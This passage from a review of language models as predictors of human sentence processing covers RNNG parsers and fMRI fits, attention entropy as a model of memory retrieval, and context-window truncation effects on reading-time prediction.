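The researchers picked eight regions of the left hemisphere in advance. Their baseline included word length, frequency, position in the text and head movement. Neither the n-gram model's surprisal nor the LSTM's improved the fit in any region. The table shows how much each RNNG measure reduced the deviance when the researchers added it to a regression that already contained both surprisal measures. A reduction has to exceed about 7.5 to be significant after correction for testing eight regions.

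| Region | Top-down surprisal | Left-corner surprisal | Top-down action count | Left-corner action count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior frontal, opercular part | 2.2 | 13.3 | 19.7 | 59.8 |
| Inferior frontal, triangular part | 0.3 | 18.4 | 8.7 | 42.0 |
| Inferior frontal, orbital part | 0.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 21.9 |
| Inferior parietal lobule | 4.1 | 25.9 | 17.4 | 44.5 |
| Angular gyrus | 3.8 | 13.2 | 19.7 | 29.8 |
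| Superior temporal gyrus | 4.1 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 30.7 |
| Superior temporal pole | 2.8 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Middle temporal pole | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Left-corner surprisal improved on the LSTM in five brain regions, while top-down surprisal did not improve on it in any. The left-corner action count improved on the LSTM in seven regions and the top-down action count in five. None of these four measures improved on it in the middle temporal pole.

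Sugimoto and colleagues conclude that the left-corner RNNG is the neurobiologically plausible model, but the surprisal results support this less clearly than the table suggests. Top-down surprisal did not improve a regression that contained LSTM surprisal, yet in six regions it improved one that contained left-corner surprisal. In the inferior parietal lobule, deviance fell by 4.1 in the first case and 48.5 in the second. The likely reason is that the two parsers' surprisals correlated at 0.99. When two predictors are nearly identical, a regression can give them large weights of opposite sign and so fit the small difference between them. That difference seems to be related to the brain signal, but this does not show which parser works more like the brain.

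Beam width makes the surprisal results more puzzling. Top-down surprisal outperformed the LSTM only with the two narrowest beams, where the parser's perplexity was far worse (243 and 210). For reading times, the same parser had needed a wide beam.

The results for the action counts are clearer. The left-corner count improved on the top-down count in six regions, and the top-down count did not improve on the left-corner count in any. However, the left-corner parser ran with a beam of 400 and the top-down parser with a beam of 1,000. Because the action count depends on how many parses the search has to bring to the next word, beam width may explain some of the difference. In an exploratory search of the whole brain, the top-down count produced effects that survived correction for the many locations tested, while the left-corner count produced effects only at an uncorrected threshold.

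The regressions let participants differ in their average signal but not in how strongly they responded to each predictor, which tends to make p-values too small. The LSTM was also a weak baseline, since it explained nothing in any region, whereas Brennan and colleagues' LSTM had fit large parts of the same network in English.

### Counting phrases

A simpler measure of parsing work, the node count, does not need a trained parser. Researchers take the correct tree for a sentence and count how many phrases a given strategy would open or build at each word. For "The fox eats worms", the four phrases are the sentence, the subject, the verb phrase and the object, and the strategies spread them differently over the words:

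| Strategy | The | fox | eats | worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom-up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Left-corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activity in a brain region should rise at "worms" if the region builds phrases bottom-up, and should already be high at "The" if it builds them top-down. Unlike the action count, the node count leaves out analyses that the reader considered and dropped, so it describes a reader who always finds the right structure immediately.

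Studies that use node counts disagree about which parsing strategy best fits brain activity. Nelson and colleagues (2017) recorded from electrodes that surgeons placed directly on the brains of epilepsy patients, which gives precise timing and location. In that data, according to a review by Hale and colleagues, left-corner and bottom-up counts fit activity in the left temporal lobe better than top-down counts did, although the pattern varied between regions. In *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* (2025), however, top-down counts were the strongest syntactic predictor of activity in language areas, with two peaks within half a second of word onset. The paper suggests that top-down counts capture how people predict upcoming structure, but notes that earlier studies found them no better than other counts, or worse.

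The location of the effects also depends on the grammar. Lopopolo, van den Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Distinguishing Syntactic Operations in the Brain*, compared phrase structure with dependency grammar, which links words to one another without grouping them into phrases. Counts based on phrase structure fit activity in the superior temporal gyrus, while the dependency measure fit activity in the middle temporal pole, where none of Sugimoto and colleagues' measures had an effect.

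### Parsers against transformers

None of the RNNG studies included a transformer, and very few studies have compared parsers with transformers on brain data. The main one is Oh, Clark and Schuler's from 2022, in which GPT-2 XL fit the fMRI signal better than a left-corner parser, although the parser had predicted reading times better. A smaller transformer may have fit the signal better still. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) tested 17 transformers on the same recordings and found that surprisal from the larger models was a worse predictor.

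Franzluebbers, Dunagan and colleagues (2024), in *Multipath parsing in the brain*, combined the two kinds of model instead. Their parser chooses its actions using the internal representations of a transformer with 560 million parameters. They tested it on fMRI recordings of 49 English and 35 Chinese speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. They computed surprisal from the parser's actions alone, leaving out the probability of the word itself. In both languages, a parser that tracked five analyses fit activity in the superior temporal gyrus better than one that tracked a single analysis.

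The comparison has three weaknesses. The researchers chose the stage of training at which the parser best matched the fMRI data, and they did not correct the significance threshold for the number of brain locations tested. They also did not control for the transformer's own word surprisal, so the study cannot show whether adding parsing improves on surprisal alone.

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026) compared the brain's responses to different sentences with the representations inside several models, including transformers, without using surprisal. On pairs of sentences chosen so that models that ignore structure would fail, the transformers' similarity patterns correlated negatively with the brain's. A model that explicitly recorded roles, such as who did what, matched the brain best. *Unified Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Processing of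 Word Order Permutations* (2026) found an effect of word order on brain activity that remained after controlling for surprisal. Both results suggest that transformers miss something about structure, but neither study tested the kind of parser that has done well on reading times. No study yet seems to have directly compared an RNNG with a well-trained transformer of moderate size on the same brain recordings.

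### A brain region is not a reading time

A good fit to a brain region and a good fit to reading times support different claims. Reading times reflect everything that happens before the reader moves on, including recognising the word, fitting it into the sentence and moving the eyes. A brain region may carry out only one of these steps. A parser could match that step closely and still predict reading times no better than a transformer if the step takes little time or runs alongside a slower one.

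The experiments also differ in that the pace was fixed, as in Merkx and Frank's EEG data. Participants could not slow down, so any extra effort had to appear in the brain signal or in poorer understanding.

Unlike surprisal, the action count also rests on the assumption that the parsing procedure itself takes effort. If it predicts activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, this supports a claim about how people parse but doesn't show whether the parser's expectations are more human-like than a transformer's. Researchers could also add action counts to regressions on reading times to test whether this effort takes time.

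A match between a model and a brain region also doesn't show that the region does what the model does. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Neuroscience of Syntax*, every area of the brain's language network responds strongly to syntactic structure, so an effect in one area but not its neighbour may reflect noise more than a difference in function. The contrast between syntactic and sequential models is also less clear than it looks. *What's Surprising About Surprisal* describes a simulation with two LSTMs, one trained on sentences from a small artificial grammar and the other on the same sentences with their words scrambled, and concludes that surprisal can reflect syntactic structure without encoding it. An LSTM's surprisal may therefore already include some of the effect of syntax, so an RNNG's better predictions show only that the LSTM did not capture all of that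 effect.

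## Attention as a model of memory retrieval

A parser's action count is one way to measure mental work that surprisal leaves out, and a transformer's attention weights may be another. At every word, these weights determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. If people slow down when they have trouble retrieving an earlier word from memory, attention weights might predict where this happens. Ryu and Lewis (2021) developed this idea in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*. In their view, the attention mechanism that gives transformers near-perfect access to the text also resembles human memory.

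### Queries as retrieval cues

Cue-based retrieval can account for some of the agreement errors that readers miss. In the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table", the word "are" prompts the reader to search memory with two cues, "subject" and "plural". "Key" matches only the first cue and "cabinets" only the second, so readers sometimes retrieve "cabinets" by mistake and miss the error. Readers slow down at "are", but less than they do in "The key to the cabinet are on the table", where neither noun is plural. Psycholinguists call this effect agreement attraction.

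The parts of attention correspond to the parts of this theory:

| Cue-based retrieval | Attention |
|---|---|
| cues from the current word | query |
| features of an item in memory | key |
| how well the item matches the cues | score |
| what the reader gets back | value |

Earlier computer models of retrieval relied on features that researchers picked by hand, such as "subject" and "plural". This is manageable for agreement, but a verb like "cut" would also need a cue such as "able to cut things", and nobody has a principled way to list every such feature. A transformer instead learns its queries and keys by predicting the next word. However, its attention returns a weighted mixture of everything, whereas a reader in the theory retrieves the single best match.

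### Agreement errors in GPT-2

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that run in parallel and have their own queries, keys and values. Ryu and Lewis searched the 144 heads for ones that link a verb to its subject, and found that head4_3 did so about 59 percent of the time. They then compared sentences with and without a distracting noun.

GPT-2's attention was more spread out when a similar noun was present, as cue-based retrieval predicts. In ungrammatical sentences, a distracting noun that matched the verb in number lowered the verb's surprisal, and people also read the verb faster in such sentences. Surprisal predicted the corresponding speed-up for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", but the attention weights did not show the expected interference for these pronouns.

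The speed-up is hard to explain if attention directly measures difficulty. Widely spread attention suggests harder retrieval and therefore slower reading, yet people read "are" faster after "cabinets" than after "cabinet". Ryu and Lewis argued that interference affects reading through surprisal. If the network partly treats "cabinets" as the subject, it gives "are" a higher probability, and the lower surprisal predicts faster reading. This account keeps Levy's bottleneck, since memory affects reading only through word probabilities.

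### Normalised attention entropy

A measure that depends on finding the right head for each grammatical relation is hard to apply to ordinary text. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, adapted Ryu and Lewis's measure so that it covers every word. It starts from entropy, which is zero when all the attention falls on one earlier word and highest when it spreads evenly over all of them. Their regressions did not converge properly with plain entropy, so they made two adjustments. First, they left out the weight that the current word *i* gives to itself and rescaled the other weights to sum to one:

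$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m<i} a_{im}}$$

Then they divided the entropy by the highest value possible with that many earlier words, so that a word late in the text does not score higher merely because more words precede it. The result is normalised attention entropy (NAE), which for a single head lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{NAE}_i = -\frac{1}{\log_2 (i-1)} \sum_{j<i} \tilde{a}_{ij} \log_2 \tilde{a}_{ij}$$

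In "The key to the cabinets are", five words precede "are", so the highest possible entropy is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a head gives 0.2 of its weight to "are" itself and 0.64 to "key", then "key" has 0.64/0.8 = 0.8 after rescaling. The table continues this invented example with two other patterns.

| Attention at "are" | The | key | to | the | cabinets | Entropy (bits) | NAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
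| focused on the subject | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.48 |
| divided between the nouns | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.70 | 0.73 |
| spread evenly | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 1.00 |

A word can have a high attention weight and still contribute little. GPT-2 puts a lot of attention on the marker at the start of a text, but the value it brings in from there is close to zero. Oh and Schuler therefore also tried multiplying each weight by the size of its value, so that a weight of 0.6 on a value of size 0.1 counts for less (0.06) than a weight of 0.2 on a value of size 2 (0.4). This version of NAE did best in their exploratory data.

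NAE was computed for each head in the last layer of GPT-2 small and summed across heads. The regressions controlled for word length, position, frequency and GPT-2's surprisal. In Natural Stories, an increase of one standard deviation in NAE was associated with 6.87 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with 2.56 for surprisal in the same regression. In the Dundee eye-tracking data, NAE had no reliable effect.

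A second measure, the total change in attention weights from one word to the next, predicted reading times in both corpora. Its effect was 6.59 milliseconds in Natural Stories and 1.05 milliseconds in Dundee, where surprisal had an effect of 3.81 milliseconds. The two attention measures had a correlation of at least 0.90, and in Natural Stories adding the second to NAE did not significantly improve the predictions.

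Both measures correlated only weakly with GPT-2's surprisal, at about 0.3 in Natural Stories and 0.4 in Dundee, so they capture something other than surprisal. Part of this may reflect how GPT-2 splits words rather than memory. Oh and Schuler added up the values for the fragments of a word, so a rare word that GPT-2 splits into three pieces gets a much higher NAE than a common word with equally spread attention. The controls for length and frequency should remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

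### One retrieval per word

If every attention head performs a retrieval, GPT-2 small retrieves 144 times at each word, and larger models retrieve hundreds of times. Cue-based theories allow one or two retrievals per word, because people can keep only one to three items in focus and fetching another takes time. Timkey and Linzen (2023) raised this objection in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* and built a model with a single attention head to address it.

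Their model is a simple recurrent network with attention added. At each word it goes through three steps:

1. It combines the current word with its previous state to produce a query.
2. It compares the query with the keys of all earlier words and retrieves a weighted mixture of their values.
3. It uses the mixture and the current word to compute a new state, from which it predicts the next word, and a key and value for the current word, which it stores.

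Timkey and Linzen chose a simple recurrent network, whose state loses information quickly, over an LSTM so that information from further back has to come through the model's single retrieval. This limits access to earlier words but not their storage, since all their keys and values stay available without decay.

They trained 15 copies of the model on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Ten of these also learned to give each word a grammatical label describing how it combines with its neighbours, with either a small or a large weight on this second task. With the small weight, the model had a perplexity of 63.3, against 76.2 for a version without attention and 65.3 for an LSTM of about the same size, so the single retrieval did not make it less accurate than other small recurrent networks. On about 17,000 subject–verb pairs from Wikipedia, the models gave the subject their highest attention weight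 far more often than chance, and those trained on grammatical labels did so most often.

The main test used an experiment by Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg (2022), in which people memorised a verb, read the beginning of a sentence and judged whether the verb could continue it. Every verb was wrong in number, meaning or both. Some beginnings contained an attractor, a noun that fits the verb but is not its subject.

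| What is wrong | No attractor | With an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| number | "The drawer with the handle really open" | "handles" |
| meaning | "The drawer with the handle really cuts" | "knife" |
| both | "The drawer with the handle really cut" | "handles", "knife" or "knives" |

Timkey and Linzen assumed that people notice the error when they retrieve the true subject. They estimated the chance of this as the subject's share of the verb's attention to the two nouns. If the subject, "drawer", receives 0.22 and "knife" receives 0.18, the predicted chance of rejecting the verb is 0.22/0.40, or 55 percent. They also checked whether the model's surprisal was lower where people accepted the verb more often.

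| Human result | Surprisal | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| a noun that fits in number makes the verb more acceptable | reproduced | reproduced |
| a noun that fits in meaning does the same | reproduced | reproduced |
| the two effects are about equally large | reproduced | number effect too strong |
| the effects add up when both apply | reproduced | reproduced |
| without an attractor, people reject the verb 75–90 percent of the time | not tested | predicted 53–56 percent |

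The last row reflects how broadly the model spreads its attention. It often drew on many earlier words at once, and nothing in its training discouraged this. Timkey and Linzen suggest adding a penalty for spread-out attention.

GPT-2's surprisal also reproduced the human pattern, so the single-head model did not predict people's judgements better than a standard transformer. Its advantage is that its attention measure is easier to interpret. In GPT-2, head4_3 showed interference from number but not from meaning, while another head that Ryu and Lewis had identified showed interference from meaning but not from number, so a researcher's conclusion about memory would depend on which head they picked. The experiment also measured acceptability, which is only indirect evidence about reading times, and the model matched the direction of the effects better than their size.

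### Retrieving phrases

The single-head model stores one item per word, whereas many retrieval theories assume that readers store phrases. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with Transformer Grammar (Sartran and colleagues, 2022), which works like a top-down RNNG but uses attention instead of LSTMs.

Transformer Grammar restricts what each position can attend to. When it closes a phrase, it first computes a single list of numbers for the whole phrase, using attention only to the material inside it. From then on, the words inside are out of reach, and later positions can attend only to the finished phrase. In "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves", the two kinds of model can draw on different items at "leaves":

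| Model | Earlier items within reach at "leaves" |
|---|---|
| standard transformer | "The", "violinist", "that", "the", "conductor", "followed" |
| Transformer Grammar | the open sentence, the finished phrase "The violinist that the conductor followed", the open verb phrase |

Yoshida and colleagues trained a Transformer Grammar and a standard transformer, each with 252 million parameters, on the same 1.8 million sentences of newspaper text, with three random seeds per model. An automatic parser supplied the training trees. They gave Transformer Grammar the correct structure of every sentence in Natural Stories, computed NAE for both models and used it to predict 724,883 self-paced reading times. Their baseline included surprisal from both models, the frequencies of words and short word sequences, and the number of items on the parser's stack.

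| Predictor added | Transformer Grammar | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| NAE, with the correct parse | 96.3 | 35.2 |
| NAE, with ten parses | 76.6 | 28.0 |
| surprisal | 265 | 299 |

The numbers are gains in log-likelihood. For the last row, the baseline included both models' NAE but not their surprisal. With the correct parse, an increase of one standard deviation in NAE was associated with 2.91 ms of extra reading time for Transformer Grammar and 1.77 ms for the standard transformer.

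A reader in the middle of a sentence doesn't yet know its correct structure. To account for this, Yoshida and colleagues used an RNNG's beam search to find ten possible parses at each word, computed NAE for each one and averaged the results, weighted by the parses' probabilities (second row). Transformer Grammar kept its advantage. The standard transformer's gain also fell, although it uses no parses, so changes in the baseline probably explain part of the drop.

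Adding both models' NAE improved the regression more than adding either one alone. Transformer Grammar did better on several kinds of verb, which often require the reader to find a subject. The standard transformer did better only on possessive pronouns such as "her", which refer back to a particular noun. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people have two memory representations, one of phrases and one of words.

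That conclusion goes further than the data support, because two imperfect measures of the same quantity would also each add something to the other. The researchers tested a third model, a version of Transformer Grammar that sees the phrase labels but never combines a phrase into one item. Its NAE and the full model's also each added something to the other, which by the same reasoning would suggest yet another representation.

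The stripped-down version's results also weaken the case for combining phrases. With the standard transformer's NAE in the baseline, the full model gained 96.1 (standard deviation 15.9 across random seeds) and the stripped-down one gained 86.3 (standard deviation 31.8). The difference between them is smaller than either standard deviation, so much of the advantage over the standard transformer may come from access to the phrase structure in any form.

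It is also unclear which kind of interference Transformer Grammar measures. Yoshida and colleagues introduce the idea with an earlier experiment in which readers were slower at "was complaining" after "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous" than after a similar phrase in which "warehouse" was not a subject. But by the time Transformer Grammar reaches "was complaining", it has combined the whole phrase about the resident into one item, so the two nouns cannot compete for attention at that verb. The model's NAE did predict reading times independently of a measure of how far back a word's connections reach, so it is not just a proxy for distance. This result fits interference between phrases, but not the textbook case of interference between nouns inside and outside a phrase.

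The standard transformer's surprisal, however, predicted reading times better than Transformer Grammar's, although each again explained some variation that the other did not. Explicit phrase structure improved the measure of retrieval but worsened the measure of expectation, and expectation accounted for far more of the variation in reading times. The result may differ for brain data. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wolfman and colleagues in which Transformer Grammar's probabilities fit brain activity better than a standard transformer's.

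### Heads trained on grammatical links

Another option is to train the attention heads to find the words that grammar connects. Mielczarek, Bernard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Modelling Expectation-based and Memory-based Predictors of Human Reading Times*, using a transformer with one layer and two heads. They trained one head to attend to the word the current word depends on, if that word came earlier, and the other to attend to earlier words that depend on the current one. In "Peter bought a car from Abigail", the first head should link "car" to "bought", and the second should link "bought" to "Peter". An automatic parser labelled these links in the training text, 100 million words of Wikipedia.

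The heads learned the task well. The links that the researchers extracted from them matched the parser's for 87 percent of words, and attention became more concentrated, with its average entropy falling from above 1.1 to below 0.1. The model predicted text less well than a standard version, with a perplexity of 58.88 compared with 46.75. However, the standard version was also about twice as large, because Mielczarek and colleagues let an automatic search choose the best settings for each model separately.

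Since each head now attends almost entirely to one word, entropy is no longer informative. Mielczarek and colleagues instead counted the distance from each word back to the farther of the two words that the heads selected. "Car" is two words from "bought", so the distance should be 2. They tested this measure and surprisal on the UCL sentences, which have both self-paced reading and eye-tracking data. The gains below are in log-likelihood per observation, multiplied by 100,000.

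| Predictors | Self-paced | First fixation | Gaze duration | Go-past time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard model's surprisal | 1.4 | 103 | 103 | 131 |
| grammar-trained model's surprisal | 4.7 | 52 | 49 | 62 |
| the same, plus distance from its heads | 7.4 | 62 | 56 | 78 |
| standard model's surprisal, plus distance from a separate parser | 6.8 | 143 | 134 | 184 |
| GPT-2 small's surprisal | 17.1 | 147 | 140 | 201 |

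The grammar-trained model fit self-paced reading data better than its standard counterpart but eye-tracking data worse. GPT-2 small, using surprisal alone, beat both on every measure. Where distance did improve the fit, its effect did not always match memory theories, which predict slower reading for longer links. When Mielczarek and colleagues took the distances from the separate parser, longer links were associated with slower self-paced reading but faster reading in all three eye-tracking measures. They considered several explanations, including that the words in between help the reader predict what is coming, but could not settle on one.

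### What attention adds to surprisal

Ryu and Lewis later moved away from the idea that memory acts only through surprisal. In slides from 2022, *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, they described GPT as a "predictive cue-based retrieval parser" and reported that attention entropy predicts reading times independently of surprisal. Their full theory appeared in 2025 as "Memory for prediction". Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, summarise its central case, which compares two kinds of relative clause:

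- "The firemen that called the residents attacked the house"
- "The firemen that the residents called attacked the house"

People read the second sentence more slowly than the first at two places, "the residents" and "called". Surprisal predicts the slowdown at "the residents", because this type of clause is rarer and "the" is the first sign of it. By "called", the type of clause is clear, and GPT-2's surprisal does not differ between the two sentences. Attention entropy does differ at "called", but it doesn't predict the slowdown at "the residents". Each measure explains one slowdown, so the theory needs both.

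Dotlačil and Takmaz looked for a single measure that covers both places. They used a transformer that applies the same layer six times, with each pass intended to lower a quantity called energy, which is low when a word fits its context. For one attention head with scores *s* and weights *p*, the attention part of the energy is

$$E = -\ln \sum_j e^{s_j} = -\sum_j p_j s_j - H(p)$$

where *H* is the entropy of the weights, here in nats. Scores of 2, 0 and 1 give an average score of 1.58 and an entropy of 0.83, so the energy is −2.41. The formula shows that energy is not simply another version of attention entropy. More spread-out attention lowers the energy, which would suggest easier reading. Energy can rise at a difficult word only if poor matches between query and keys outweigh the spread.

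In 24 pairs of relative clauses, energy on the fifth pass was much higher for the verb in the harder sentence (t = 15.3), while surprisal did not differ (t = 0.1). The difference in energy disappeared on the sixth and last pass. Energy also improved the fit to reading times beyond surprisal and attention entropy in Natural Stories and both versions of the UCL data. The relative-clause result is less secure than it looks from the t-value, because the researchers took the energy from the word before the verb, which is "that" in the easy sentence and "residents" in the hard one. Some of the difference may come from comparing two different words.

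The choice of word at which to measure attention matters because a transformer computes the surprisal of "called" before it processes "called" itself. It then uses the attention weights at "called" to predict the next word, so those weights cannot explain the surprisal of "called". They can represent the effort of connecting the word to the sentence once the reader has recognised it, which is how Oh and Schuler, Timkey and Linzen, and Yoshida and colleagues use them. Measuring attention one word earlier, as Dotlačil and Takmaz do with energy, instead captures the effort of preparing for the next word.

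Surprisal also leaves researchers fewer choices. A model gives each word in a text one surprisal value, and the link between surprisal and reading time is derived from theory. For an attention measure, researchers must choose a layer, a way of combining heads and a way of weighting values. The estimated effect of attention also varies between studies. In Natural Stories, Oh and Schuler found that attention entropy had more than twice the effect of surprisal (6.87 against 2.56 milliseconds per standard deviation), but for Yoshida and colleagues' standard transformer, the effect of surprisal was three times that of attention entropy (5.31 against 1.77). The studies used different models and types of regression, so neither ratio is a reliable estimate of how much retrieval matters.

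Attention entropy does not explain the large slowdowns in controlled sentences either, if its effect is the same size as in ordinary text. Nusbaumer and colleagues' readers took 93 milliseconds longer at "leaves" after "that the conductor followed". Even with Oh and Schuler's larger estimate of its effect, NAE would have to rise by more than 13 standard deviations to produce that delay. Either the slowdown from retrieval grows much faster than linearly in difficult sentences, or attention entropy captures only a small part of it.

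Most of the positive evidence for attention entropy also comes from self-paced reading of the ten Natural Stories texts. Merkx and Frank suggest that people rely more on retrieval when they cannot look back. This could explain why NAE failed on Dundee, but the energy measure did predict the UCL eye-tracking data. Yoshida and colleagues have not yet tested Transformer Grammar's attention on eye-tracking data.

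## Cutting the context to a few words

The models in the previous section could reach every earlier word and differed in how they searched for it. Researchers also limit memory more crudely, by showing an ordinary language model only the last few words before the target word and computing surprisal as usual. In "The violinist that the conductor followed leaves", a model with a one-word window has to predict "leaves" from "followed" alone, without access to the subject, "violinist".

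Readers clearly remember more than a few words. The method is useful because it changes the context while keeping the network the same. Comparisons between n-gram models and neural networks cannot separate the effect of context from the effect of the model, because n-gram models use less context and also estimate probabilities differently.

### Windows inside the sentence

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022), in *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, compared models given the previous one, two, four, six, nine or nineteen words, or all the preceding words in the sentence. They never included text from earlier sentences. The human data were 212,649 gaze durations from Dundee and 9,217 from BCCWJ-EyeTrack, a Japanese corpus that records reading times for phrases instead of words.

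For English, the researchers used the four sizes of GPT-2. They also trained an LSTM and two transformers in each language on about 4 million sentences, with three random seeds per model. An ordinary model rarely has to predict a mid-sentence word with almost no preceding text, so a short window could distort its predictions for reasons unrelated to memory. To prevent this, they cut the training sentences at random points, shuffled the pieces and put a special marker at each cut. The models learned that nothing before the marker was relevant, and in the tests the researchers put the same marker before each shortened context.

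The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of gaze duration, in log-likelihood per observation multiplied by 1,000.

| Language | Model | Whole sentence | Four words | Two words | One word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-2 XL | 5.6 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| English | GPT-2 small | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| English | own transformer, 335M parameters | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
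| English | own transformer, 29M | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| English | own LSTM, 27M | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Japanese | own transformer, 404M | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Japanese | own transformer, 55M | 10.7 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Japanese | own LSTM, 54M | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 |

A one-word window never reduced the models' fit to human reading. It improved the fit significantly for every Japanese model and for the larger English models, but not reliably for the two smallest English models. In English, larger models improved more, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between size and improvement.

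The English result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. With a one-word window, the best score was 7.6, from GPT-2 small, while the small LSTM scored 7.4 with the whole sentence. Truncation mostly brought large models up to the level that small ones had already reached. In Japanese, truncation raised the best score from 10.7 with the full sentence to 12.8.

When Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained in the usual way, without the special training, the advantage of short windows was slightly smaller. They could not give GPT-2 the special training, so its gains in the table may be underestimates.

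They also tried a more gradual limit, deleting distant words at random. They always kept the nearest few words, because deleting those made the fit worse. Beyond them, the chance of deletion rose with distance. With one setting, the first word past the protected ones was deleted a quarter of the time, the next half the time, the next three-quarters of the time, and everything further back always. The results were much the same as with a sharp cut.

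If readers do use long context for particular grammatical links, truncation should worsen predictions most at words whose grammatical partners are far away. The researchers tested this on words late in their sentences. In English, giving the model the whole sentence didn't help, even at words with distant partners. In Japanese, it helped when the partners were two or three phrases away, but not when they were further. The type of link seemed to matter more than its length. In English, the whole sentence helped most with interjections and similar discourse words, and least with forms of "to be" that link a subject to a description (p = 0.012). The researchers warn that this p-value would be less convincing if they corrected for all the comparisons they could have made.

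### What a short window changes besides memory

A shorter window always raised perplexity, so these models fit human reading better while predicting text worse. Kuribayashi and colleagues admit that the missing memory may not be the reason for the better fit. A model with little context also makes less confident predictions. Raising the temperature of a full-context model, which means dividing all of its scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax step, would also even out the probabilities and might improve the fit without removing any memory.

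Wilcox and colleagues mention a concern from earlier work that short windows lower the probability of very rare words, which often become likely only in a longer context. This bias could help a large model predict reading times, because it raises surprisals that are otherwise too low.

Oh and Schuler's *Word Frequency Modulates the Effects of Model Size and Training Data Amount* provides evidence that large models' problems in predicting reading are mainly with rare words. The study used Pythia models of four sizes at five stages of training, and ten reading measures from five English corpora. Model size and training data affected prediction errors most on the rarest fifth of words. Adding word frequency to the regression also helped more when the surprisal came from a larger model trained on more text. Frequency seems to correct part of the error in large models' surprisal, and a short context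 window may do the same by making surprisal more like frequency.

A little algebra shows why. Surprisal splits into a part that depends only on how common the word *w* is, and a part that depends on the context *c*:

$$-\log_2 P(w \mid c) = -\log_2 P(w) - \log_2 \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

The last logarithm is the pointwise mutual information between the word and its context. For a word that occurs once in 65,536 words, the frequency part is 16 bits. If the whole sentence raises the word's probability to 1/16, the context removes 12 bits and the surprisal is 4 bits. If the preceding word alone raises it only to 1/1,024, the context removes 6 bits and the surprisal is 10 bits. With no context, the surprisal is the full 16 bits.

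Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, show that surprisal and mutual information predict reading times equally well once the regression controls for frequency. They then removed the part of surprisal that frequency predicts linearly, leaving a purely contextual measure. This measure explained much less of the variation in reading times than ordinary surprisal does, so earlier work may have overstated the role of context.

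If a regression already includes an accurate measure of word frequency, adding surprisal computed without any context should not improve it. An improvement from a one-word window must therefore come from information about which words occur together or from a flaw in the frequency measure. The frequency measure in the 2022 study may have had such a flaw. It averaged the frequencies of a word's fragments, so a rare word built from common fragments could count as common. A model with a short window can assign low probability to fragments that seldom occur together, so its surprisal could make up for the error. English words in Dundee have 1.3 fragments on average and the Japanese phrases have 3.4, and truncation helped more in Japanese. This could be a coincidence, since the two languages also differ in structure, but it is a reason to be cautious about the larger Japanese gain.

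### Word pairs beyond frequency

Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, however. In *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, Goodkind and Bicknell (2021) tested whether bigram probability, the probability of a word given only the previous word, helped to predict gaze durations in the Dundee corpus. Their regression already included word frequency and surprisal from a strong full-context model, which mixed an LSTM with an n-gram model, both trained on about 800 million words of news. Bigram probability still improved the predictions, and so did trigram probability, which uses the previous two words.

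The bigram predictor might have helped only by correcting the strong model's mistakes. To check this, the researchers calculated how much weight the bigram model should get if the only aim were to predict text. The best weight was 7 percent, which improved perplexity only from about 73 to 72. They then calculated the weight implied by the readers' behaviour. The regression coefficients were 1.49 for bigram probability and 2.30 for surprisal, so bigrams had 1.49/3.79, or 39 percent, of the total. A language model with that mixture would have a perplexity of 90. For trigrams, the best weight for predicting text was 8 percent, and the weight implied by the readers' behaviour was 44 percent. Readers therefore relied on the nearest words far more than good prediction requires.

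The effect was strongest while people were reading the word itself. Spillover from the previous word's bigram probability implied a weight of only 16 percent, which Goodkind and Bicknell thought was close enough to the best value to need no special explanation.

They offer two kinds of explanation. One is that the eyes, through long practice, recognise common word pairs quickly, whatever the sentence is about. The other is that a reader's memory of the earlier text gets noisier with distance, so the nearest words count for more. Truncation would be a crude model of memory only if the second explanation is right. The eyes cannot see words several positions back clearly, so those words should matter only on the memory account, but they did not test this.

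### Models that resemble n-gram models

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* extends the argument about nearby words to models that keep their full context. Michaelov and Levy measured how n-gram-like each model was by correlating its surprisals, over all the words in a reading corpus, with surprisals from simple counts of words, word pairs or word triples.

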